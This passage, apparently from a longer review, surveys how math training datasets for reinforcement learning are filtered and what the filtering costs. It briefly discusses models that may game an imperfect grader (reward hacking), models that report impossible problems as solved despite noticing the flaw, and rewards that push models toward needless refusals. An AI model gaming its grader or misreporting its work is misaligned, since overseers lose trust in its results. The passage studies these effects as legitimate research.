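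Some of the overlap comes from curators who used a benchmark as training data. Omni-MATH, for example, is a set of olympiad problems with no separate training portion. Li and colleagues found exact copies of 97% of its problems in Skywork-OR1, 79% in DeepScaleR and 58% in Big-Math. A later dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of Omni-MATH, which it got indirectly through DeepScaleR and Big-Math.

In other cases, the benchmark came later and reused a public problem. One problem in Big-Math asks for the maximum number of moves in a game that ends with the number 2ⁿ in one of nine cells. The reference answer is

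$$2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{n}{i}-1$$

IMO-AnswerBench, released months after Big-Math, includes a problem about the same game, with an irrelevant genie added and n set to 40. Substituting 40 into the formula gives 200,293,447, which is the benchmark's answer. A model that had learned the formula in training could answer the test question without working out the game.

Screening for overlap can also remove problems that merely resemble a test question. He et al. describe a question that asks how many routes cross a 20×20 grid and why a formula the asker had seen works. The screening matched it with an AIME problem about paths on an 8×8 grid that change direction exactly four times. Both involve counting paths, but the answer to one doesn't give the answer to the other. Filters like this one can therefore remove many problems on topics that are common in benchmarks.

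Huang and colleagues trained two models on DeepScaleR and on the DAPO dataset, with and without the leaked problems, and the average score was 0.2 to 1.7 points higher without them. They suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. Chance could also explain at least the smaller gains, since the paper gives two different scores, 29.3 and 29.6, for the larger model trained on the cleaned DAPO dataset.

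### Faulty and hard-to-grade problems that remain

Auditors have also checked whether the remaining problems are usable. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning, the dataset in which nearly half of the problems are converted proofs. None of the audited problems was multiple-choice. A large language model judged each problem four times, and the researchers kept it only if all four judgements were favourable. They removed 4,471 problems (11.7%).

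| Main reason | Removed | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer is a plain-language description | 1,623 | 36% |
| Question or reference answer is incomplete | 987 | 22% |
| Question is ambiguous | 433 | 10% |
| Question needs a figure | 217 | 5% |
| Question asks for a proof, method or open-ended response | 196 | 4% |
| Reference answer is wrong or omits solutions | 154 | 3% |
| Other difficulty with the answer's form | 105 | 2% |
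| Unclassified | 756 | 17% |

About 39% of the removals were due only to the form of the answer. A model-based verifier could probably grade many of these problems, so the decision to remove them depends on the choice of grader as much as on the quality of the problems. Another 40% of the removed problems had a real defect, such as missing information or a wrong answer.

The audit is strict because a problem must receive four favourable judgements to be kept. If the model wrongly rejected sound problems in 3% of its judgements, and these errors were independent, the rule would remove 11% of sound problems. The errors are probably not independent, which would make the loss smaller. The researchers report almost the same retention rate for two halves of the data, which shows that the auditor was consistent but doesn't establish that its judgements were correct.

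The audit probably undercounts wrong reference answers. The researchers asked the model to analyse the problem type, answer format and possible risks, which is easier than solving the problem. A converted proof with no solution, like the triangle problem described earlier, could pass if it looked like an ordinary calculation.

*Open-rs*, a set of 7,000 problems compiled from other mathematics datasets, has a more serious problem with wrong answers. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on how to distribute rewards within a solution, reports an error rate of 15 (presumably percent) from a manual inspection. The errors were concentrated in problems that looked fairly easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these problems had a wrong reference answer, as one would expect if curators estimated difficulty from how often a model failed to match the stored answer.

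Answer-format filters also miss some of the questions they are meant to remove. He et al. found multiple-choice and true-or-false style questions in DeepMath after filtering, and acknowledged that a model could guess the answers.

### How much an integer-only rule would remove

*ReDiPPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used only the DeepMath problems with integer answers, because a simple program can grade these reliably. This stricter rule left 40,188 problems, or about 39% of the dataset, even though the DeepMath curators had already selected problems with answers that a program could check.

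The excluded problems include DeepMath's sample problem, a line integral with the answer 2π. They also include problems whose answer is a formula. For example, one DeepMath problem asks for the largest possible sum of the squares of all sides and diagonals of a polygon whose n corners lie on a circle of radius 1. The answer is n². A curator could set n to 10 and store 100 as the answer, but the model would not have to find the general rule.

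The share would differ for other datasets, since DeepMath contains a lot of university-level mathematics and school word problems probably have integer answers more often. The 39% covers only problems that survive without rewriting, and curators can convert some other answers to integers, as the DAPO team did.

### The DAPO++ experiment

Counting shows only which problems a dataset contains and how many other datasets share them. Measuring what a model would have learned from the missing problems requires training models on different data. Huang and colleagues did this with DAPO++, a version of the DAPO dataset in which they replaced the leaked items with Stack Exchange problems. They trained two Qwen3 models and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

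| Training data | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Original DAPO | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| DAPO without leaked items | 15.0 | 29.3 or 29.6 |
| DAPO++ | 15.7 | 29.6 |

DAPO++ improved the smaller model's score by 0.7 points over the cleaned dataset. The larger model gained 0.3 points or nothing, depending on which of the cleaned dataset's two scores is used as the baseline.

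Even the smaller model's gain may not come from using Stack Exchange problems. Compared with the original dataset, DAPO++ also has no leaked items, and its replacements were selected to be easy to learn from. It is also larger than the cleaned dataset. Replacing the leaked items with equally learnable problems from a common source would have separated the effect of the source from the effects of these other differences.

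The selection for learnability was also rough. The researchers trained a model on the Stack Exchange problems alone and picked the problems that it solved after training but not before. If they based this on one attempt before and one after, a problem that the model solves half the time both before and after training would have a 25% chance of looking learnable.

The researchers also trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of the other sources. The average score on eight benchmarks, including the one used to choose the best version of each model, was 15.5 before training. It rose to between 19.6 and 21.9 for every source except GSM8K, which lowered it to 7.6. Advanced forum questions from Stack Exchange raised it to 19.8, slightly below the 20.0 for a set of 1,829 basic arithmetic word problems.

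On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the smaller model did best when trained on DeepMath, scoring 41.7% against 35.9% with DAPO++, but the larger model scored 47.0% with DeepMath and 55.4% with DAPO++. The less common source therefore had no consistent advantage outside mathematics either. All of these models trained on problems with checkable answers, so the results do not show what proofs or open-ended questions would have added.

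## Training experiments that put excluded problems back

Training the same model with and without the excluded problems would directly test whether they matter, but few researchers have done this cleanly. The DAPO++ experiment changed where the problems came from, but every problem still had a checkable answer. Other experiments change the kind of problem, the form of the answer or the difficulty. Nearly all of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and have only one reported run per dataset, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

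### Removing proofs from worked examples

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing proof questions would improve their dataset OpenThoughts-114K. The dataset has about 114,000 questions, 89,000 of them in mathematics, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They had filtered out solutions with wrong final answers, but this check is less accurate for proofs.

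They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on eight benchmarks. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Tests | With proofs | Without proofs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (3) | 21.8 ± 0.5 | 15.2 ± 2.9 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics (3) | 62.0 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Science (2) | 41.9 ± 0.6 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | +2.3 |
| All eight | 41.9 ± 0.6 | 39.4 ± 1.3 | −2.5 |

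The paper's caption gives an average loss of 5.6 points, but the paper's scores give 2.5. Most of that loss is in code, where Guha and colleagues removed no questions, and the code score after training without proofs has a large standard error. The drop in mathematics is smaller than its uncertainty, and the science score improved. They also don't report how many proofs they removed or whether they replaced them, so the dataset without proofs may simply have been smaller.

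The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. A proof can be a good example to imitate even if no program can grade it, whereas reinforcement learning needs a grade for every new proof the model writes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for keeping proofs in imitation data and almost no evidence about RLVR. None of the eight benchmarks tests proof writing, so the results would not show any improvement in that skill.

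Another result from the same project is a reason for caution about benefits that carry over from one subject to another. Models trained on two different code datasets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA, the science benchmark. When the researchers mixed each code dataset with the same science dataset, both resulting models scored 52.7%. If proofs do help with code, that benefit might likewise disappear in a dataset with enough good code problems.

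### Rewarding whole proofs

Many proofs are available for training. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which extends reinforcement learning to problems without checkable answers, extracts 58,088 proofs from a later version of NuminaMath and trains on 90% of them. That is about ten times the 5,000 proof problems in *QED-Nano*. The cleaning was simple and mostly removed headings, labels and stray punctuation.

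Grading the proofs is harder. Yang and colleagues, whose graders judge whole proofs, leave training a proof writer to future work. They tested whether a grader could pick the best of several proofs, using 18 competition problems with 48 candidate proofs each, all marked by humans. Their 8-billion-parameter grader chose better proofs than the model they built it from. Picking the best proof is easier than supplying rewards, because the proof writer doesn't change in response to the grader's mistakes.

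Their test results suggest how noisy the rewards would be. The 8-billion-parameter grader rejected about 57% of the incorrect proofs in their test set, up from 44% before training. Since its overall accuracy was 76.8%, it must have accepted about 90% of the correct ones. If a model wrote 100 proofs and 20 were correct, the grader would accept about 18 of the correct proofs and 34 of the incorrect ones, so about two-thirds of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. Training could still favour correct proofs on average, because the grader accepts them about twice as often as incorrect ones. The 32-billion-parameter version is more accurate, but the paper doesn't break down its errors in the same way.

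*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) avoids some of this noise by rewarding reasoning steps that pass a formal check. On logic questions, the method gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average accuracy 3.2 points above the best competing method, and 4.9 points above it on the hard questions. On two measures of how well the steps hold up to formal checking, the gains were 2.1 and 10.8 points. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, already answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the method improved its steps but had little room to raise its accuracy.

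These logic questions have checkable answers, so an ordinary answer-format filter could have kept them. The gain therefore comes from a stricter reward, not from restoring excluded problems. None of these projects reports a direct test, which would compare two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in whether the training suite includes proofs.

### Training on equations, sets and matrices

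The evidence is better for problems with complicated answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 mathematics and physics problems whose answers are all equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They compared it with seven other training datasets, including OpenMathReasoning and DeepScaleR, and found that the answers in those are much shorter, mostly numbers, option letters or short pieces of text.

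The problems are synthetic. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did most of the work:

1. It took 9,573 topics from two classification systems for research subjects and described 40 ways of testing each one.
2. It wrote a problem for each description and revised the ones that tested only recall.
3. It removed problems that had several parts, lacked necessary information or gave away the answer.
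4. It solved each remaining problem eight times. The researchers kept a problem if at least five of the answers were equivalent, and used the shared answer as the reference answer.

The same model then graded answers during training, so if one of its own mistakes had become a reference answer, it would probably mark that mistake correct. The collection also restores only one excluded category and still has no proofs or multi-part questions.

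Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models on the collection with GRPO. The table shows the models' scores, before and after training, on PrincipiaBench, a test of existing questions with the same kinds of answers as the collection, and on two tests with simpler answers.

| Starting model | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2024 (integers) | GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 12.8 → 22.9 | 8.0 → 15.5 | 27.4 → 39.7 |
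| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 3.8 → 19.1 | 0.8 → 18.3 | 11.7 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.3 → 29.7 | 12.5 → 22.7 | 18.1 → 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning mode) | 41.2 → 48.5 | 71.9 → 81.1 | 53.7 → 57.5 |

The gains carry over to other answer formats. But the first three models are base models, which tend to improve a lot with any reasonable reinforcement learning, so comparing datasets is more informative. Qwen3-4B-Base was also trained on DeepScaleR, which consists of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. With GPT-OSS-120B grading both runs, PrincipiaBench scores were 27.4 for DeepScaleR and 29.7 for Principia. The averages over all tests were 30.5 and 31.8.

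### Holding the topics fixed and changing the answers

DeepScaleR and Principia also differ in size, topics and authorship. To isolate the effect of answer format, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B write two more datasets on the same topics, one with numerical answers and one with multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each.

| Training answers | Problems | PrincipiaBench | SuperGPQA (multiple-choice) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
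|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, sets etc. | 249,000 | 29.7 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| Numbers | 300,000 | 27.3 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Multiple-choice | 350,000 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 25.2 |

Training on complicated answers raised the score by 2.3 points on the test that requires them. It made almost no difference on three of the other tests, and on AIME 2024 the model trained on numerical answers scored 4.3 points higher. Most of what the model learned from problems with numerical answers therefore carried over to problems with complicated ones. This is reassuring for curators who keep only short answers, as long as the filter doesn't change the mix of topics, but in practice it often does. An integer-only rule removes many probability problems because their answers are fractions, and an experiment that holds topics fixed can't measure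 the effect of losing them.

The multiple-choice result supports the curators who drop such questions. Training on multiple-choice questions gave the worst scores on every test, even the multiple-choice ones. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to work backwards from the options. However, a language model wrote these options, and Guo and colleagues' experiments with distractors suggest that better options might have helped.

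A model trained on complicated and numerical answers together averaged 29.9, less than with either dataset alone. Training two models separately and averaging their parameters gave a score of 33.2. Guha and colleagues found a similar drop in imitation training, where a mixture of the two best sources of code questions averaged 41.3 over their benchmarks and a mixture of sixteen averaged 36.4. The additional sources had performed worse individually, so the drop may reflect their quality more than their variety.

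Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how much existing models rely on answer options by removing them from mathematics and engineering questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. They report that scores fell by 10–20%. For two of the strongest models, the paper's text compares the original scores with averages for all of PrincipiaBench, which includes other questions. The results table shows that on the same questions, OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2% and Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%.

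Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If o3 could solve 57.2% of the questions and guessed among ten options on the rest, it would score about 61.5%. The remaining gap of more than 7 points would have to come from other uses of the options, such as ruling out impossible answers or noticing a missed case. In one example, Qwen3-235B used the options to work out which conditions the answer had to meet. Without them, it made a false assumption and overlooked a valid case.

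### Precise rewards on fewer problems

The Principia experiments support Hayrapetyan and colleagues' preference for accurate rewards on a narrow set of tasks, but only when the grader is weak.

To compare graders, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which o3 and a common rule-based verifier, Math-Verify, disagreed. Math-Verify alone had accepted half of these answers, and o3 alone had accepted the other half. Two people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both judges agreed. Math-Verify was right in 10 of these (6%) and o3 in 158 (94%). The sample contains only disputed cases, so Math-Verify's overall error rate must be far lower than 94%. Math-Verify had wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, so the earlier finding that rule-based verifiers rarely accept wrong answers may not hold for complicated answers.

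The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different graders. Its average score before training was 13.3.

| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader mattered little for problems with short answers, but training on problems with complicated answers produced a good model only with the strongest grader. A curator limited to Math-Verify would have been right to exclude the problems with complicated answers.

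The AIME 2024 score of the model trained with general-verifier fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, which is surprising because the verifier agreed with the human judges on 83% of the disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. Reward hacking is another possible explanation, since random grading errors probably wouldn't cause such a large drop. The paper doesn't report what the model's answers looked like.

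The kind of error matters because GRPO compares rollouts with one another. Suppose that a grader accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and makes its mistakes at random. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong rollout is then

$$a - b$$

The acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones is 1 with a perfect grader. If the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because if the grader always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it every time.

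In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on two sets of 3,000 OpenMathReasoning problems, one with answers that Math-Verify could check and one with answers it couldn't. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model as an alternative grader, with or without access to the reference answer. The scores are averages over five mathematics competitions, on which Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.2 before this training.

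| Grader | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained judge with reference answers | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Trained judge without reference answers | 41.2 | 43.4 |

Training on the hard-to-check problems barely improved scores when Math-Verify graded the answers. With the trained judge as grader, these problems raised competition scores by more than 2 points over easy-to-check ones, even though the competitions' own answers are easy to check. The excluded problems can therefore be useful for training, but only with a grader that most of the pipelines described earlier did not use.

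This experiment has its own confounds. The researchers trained the judge on hard-to-check problems, partly from the same source, so it may have been better at grading those. They did not match the two sets by topic or difficulty, and a problem with a complicated answer may also be harder in other ways. The judge also reads the whole solution, so it can penalise bad reasoning as well as a wrong answer.

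The judge worked equally well for training without reference answers, although its verdicts were about 10 points less accurate. This suggests that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well a model will learn from it.

Experiments on imitation training are even less favourable to strict checking, but they don't settle the question for reinforcement learning. Guha and colleagues compared checked and unchecked solutions several times:

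- In mathematics, with 31,600 examples in each set, solutions that a GPT model had approved led to an average mathematics score of 61.4, compared with 64.8 for a random selection.
- In code, with 16,000 examples in each set, requiring Python solutions to pass generated tests lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 38.5 to 36.0.
- For the full OpenThoughts-114K dataset, checking lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5.
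- When Math-Verify replaced a language model as the checker, it cut the dataset from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the score on AIME 2025 fell from 44.0 to 22.7.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain much sound reasoning for a model to imitate. Checking answers also tends to remove harder questions, and in the Math-Verify comparison it left a smaller dataset. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a wrong grade pushes the model towards bad solutions or away from good ones.

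### Training on easy or hard problems

Pass-rate filters remove problems that give no training signal. Removing these problems doesn't show what happens when a training suite contains mainly easy or mainly hard problems.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones. They started with 220,000 mathematics problems and kept the 26,000 that one small model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then had another model, Nemotron-1.5B, make eight attempts at each remaining problem. Problems that it solved seven or eight times counted as easy, and those it solved at most once counted as hard. They trained Nemotron-1.5B on about 4,000 problems of each kind for 1,000 steps.

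The study measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. After training on easy problems, the model did worse than before when given many attempts, although its success rate on a single attempt may have risen. Training on hard problems improved pass@k, but learning was much slower. Li and colleagues explain that easy problems make the model more confident in solutions it already knows, so it tries fewer different approaches.

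The paper shows these results only as curves, and for only one model. The datasets were also small enough that, if each step used 128 problems as in the main experiments, training repeated each problem about 32 times. Some of the damage may come from repeating easy problems so often. Few curators would train only on problems that the model nearly always solves, and the experiment is weaker evidence against keeping some easy problems in a mixture.

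Hard problems can also be made usable instead of being discarded. Li and colleagues added the beginning of a written solution to the prompt as a hint. Without a hint, Nemotron-1.5B failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of the 26,000 problems. That number fell to 143 when the prompt included the first half of the solution, but only to 3,155 with the first quarter, so a short hint was often not enough.

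In the full method, the model trained for 100 steps with half of each problem's solution as a hint, then for another 1,900 steps with a quarter of it. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks, all taken without hints, rose from 53.1 to 63.3, compared with 60.4 after training on the same problems without hints. Most of the gain came from training on difficult problems, and the hints added about 3 points. The hints also roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach a given score. The method requires a written solution to each problem, and many datasets don't include them.

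Keeping easier problems may also shorten answers. Bounhar and colleagues argue that a model trained mainly on hard problems learns to associate long solutions with rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model first on a set with many moderately easy problems, then on harder ones from DeepMath. The table shows results for the original model and after each stage.

| Measure | Original | After easier problems | After harder problems |
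|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest problems | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 61.7% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

Responses became about half as long, and the average score rose by nearly 7 points. The whole rise came from the hardest Omni-MATH problems, while the average of the other five benchmarks fell slightly. The original model's responses to those Omni-MATH problems averaged almost 30,000 tokens, with a limit of 42,000, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. If so, shorter reasoning would raise the score even if the model got no better at mathematics.

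The length limit, rather than the easier problems, may have made the responses shorter. The model often hit the limit early in training, and unfinished rollouts receive no reward, so the limit alone favors shorter responses. Bounhar and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same limit but without the easier problems, which would have separated the two effects.

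## How trained models handle unanswerable and open-ended requests

The training experiments above scored models almost entirely on questions with checkable answers, so they could not show whether models learn to respond poorly to the kinds of requests that filters remove. Other researchers have tested models on two of these kinds: unanswerable problems, where the right response is to say that something is missing or wrong, and open-ended prompts.

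*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight. A rule that every problem must have one correct answer excludes this question, so training on the remaining problems never rewards a model for asking for missing information.

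### Training with and without unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained the same models with and without unanswerable problems. They took about 40,000 competition problems from DeepScaleR and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to be unanswerable. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. For instance, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers".

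Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 87% correct. Some of the other 13% probably still had answers, and training on those would have rewarded the model for refusing solvable problems.

The four models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer.

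After ordinary training, the models rarely refused to answer unanswerable problems. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems with human labels, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. Refusal was already uncommon before training, averaging no more than about 20% across three test sets. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it had the exact phrase in the answer box, so responses that pointed out the missing fact in other words were not counted.

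Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. On the researchers' own test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 90% of the time after this training, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500 but fell from 57% to 50% on AMC23, a difference of about three of that test's 40 problems. GSM8K, with 1,320 problems, gives stronger evidence of lower accuracy, with a fall from 90% to 85%.

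The right proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing about refusing when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The refusals also spread beyond mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 9% to 99%. However, all the answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical or scientific problems, so it could not have detected a model that refused every factual question, which would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

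One of the paper's examples also shows a weakness in the reward, which did not depend on the model's reason for refusing. In the original problem, someone writes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown number on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The rewritten version leaves out that the numbers start at 1. After ordinary training, the model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model that had trained on unanswerable problems wrote that infinitely many combinations fit and answered "I don't know". It was right to refuse, but its reason was wrong, because only four combinations fit and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40.

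### Why a correctness reward discourages refusal

Suppose a model estimates that a problem has probability q of being unanswerable, and that its own answer has probability p of being correct if the problem is answerable. Under the reward that Shi and colleagues used, answering earns (1 − q)p on average and refusing earns q. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

When every training problem has an answer, q is always 0 and refusing never gets more reward than guessing, however unsure the model is of its answer. A wrong guess and an honest "I don't know" both get no reward, but a guess might be right.

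In a mixed training set, a model with a 70% chance of solving a problem should refuse only if it estimates at least a 41% chance that the problem is unanswerable. With a 10% chance of solving it, the threshold drops to 9%. This reward therefore encourages a model to refuse hard problems even when it estimates only a small chance that they are unanswerable, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

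### Abstention in other reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of questions and counts more kinds of responses as abstention. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, including questions with false premises, outdated facts and missing context. Plain refusals, requests for clarification and expressions of uncertainty all count as abstention. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

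Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science questions. But both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of each training stage with Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each one. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, and the RLVR stage that followed reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, the type most like a mathematics problem with a missing fact. Abstention on those had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

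Reasoning models often seem to detect a problem with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning that were missing from the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to indicate this.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. The reasoning models still had more trouble abstaining than the ordinary versions, relative to how well each answered ordinary questions. The reasoning models typically identified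 the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going.

In the same study, 83 people identified unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. But the people had an easier task, because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to abstain in a free response.

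### Results for newer and stronger models

The strongest models of late 2026 do much better, but they still answer some questions that have no answer. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a physically impossible one. Every response had to include the status "solved" or "cannot solve", but the initial prompts did not warn about flaws. Across three recent models, 12 of 90 responses (13%) failed to reject the impossible version.

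Yang and Wang retested four models from one company with a new prompt that let them label a problem "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer valid ones. This resembles the trade-off in the training experiment, although here the researchers changed only the prompt.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages that includes questions the passages do not answer. Frontier models from the Claude and Gemini families answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without further training answered 29% to 51%. Fine-tuning the open-weight models on the task reduced both their unwarranted answers and their unnecessary refusals.

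Neither study can establish why frontier models improved. Companies rarely release versions of a model from both before and after reinforcement learning, and they may have added unanswerable problems to their training suites.

Models also vary in the kinds of flaws they detect. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a test of 274 problems with six kinds of missing or conflicting information, and no model it lists did well on all six. Several models scored higher when a number was missing than when a qualifier such as "at least" or "exactly" was disrupted. A curator who only deletes numbers would therefore give a model practice on one of the easier cases.

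Rejected problems can be a source of harder cases. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes refusal questions made from some of the submissions that failed quality control because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. To pass, a model must indicate what is wrong with the question rather than just refuse. Curators of training suites could reuse their rejects in the same way if they recorded why they rejected each one.

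### Open-ended requests

Open-ended prompts are missing from verifiable training because they have no reference answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base several times on 5,000 prompts, using the same algorithm each time. They varied the source of the prompts (competition mathematics, questions from several mostly scientific subjects, or chat requests), the source of the reward (a verifier or a reward model), or both.

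In the table of results, the AIME column averages scores from the 2024 to 2026 competitions. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and their scores reflect how often another language model preferred the tested model's response over one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Training prompts | Reward from | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
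| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, so much of the benefit carried over to requests unlike those in the training set. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 79.4 and nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics tests, except AIME. Mathematics training provided 71% of the gain from chat training on Arena-Hard, but only 45% on AlpacaEval 2.

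The starting model probably explains some of this transfer. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained as a chat assistant, and many kinds of reinforcement learning might teach it to give a complete, orderly response. A model that already converses well would have less to gain. However, the researchers found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter base model, whose Arena-Hard score rose from 45.6 to 69.0 after training on mathematics with a verifier, and to 85.1 after training on chat with a reward model.

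The reward's contribution to the gap depends on the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 7.8 when they covered several subjects. A verifier gives the same reward to any two correct explanations of an economics topic, even though they can differ a great deal in clarity and detail. Correct solutions to a competition problem may not differ much in ways that a reader cares about.

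The difference between mathematics with a verifier and chat with a reward model is 15.2 points. The reward accounts for 1.6 points if it is changed before the prompts, but 7.8 if the prompts are first changed to questions from several subjects, then the reward is changed, and then the prompts are changed to chat. Neither split is the correct one, because the reward and the prompts interact. The experiment also can't include chat prompts with a verifier, since there is nothing to verify.

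Training with a reward model might raise a model's scores from the judge without making the model more useful. Chat training's advantage on Arena-Hard was still 14.2 points after adjusting for length and formatting, but it shrank to 7.7 when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge. The order of the models stayed the same, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

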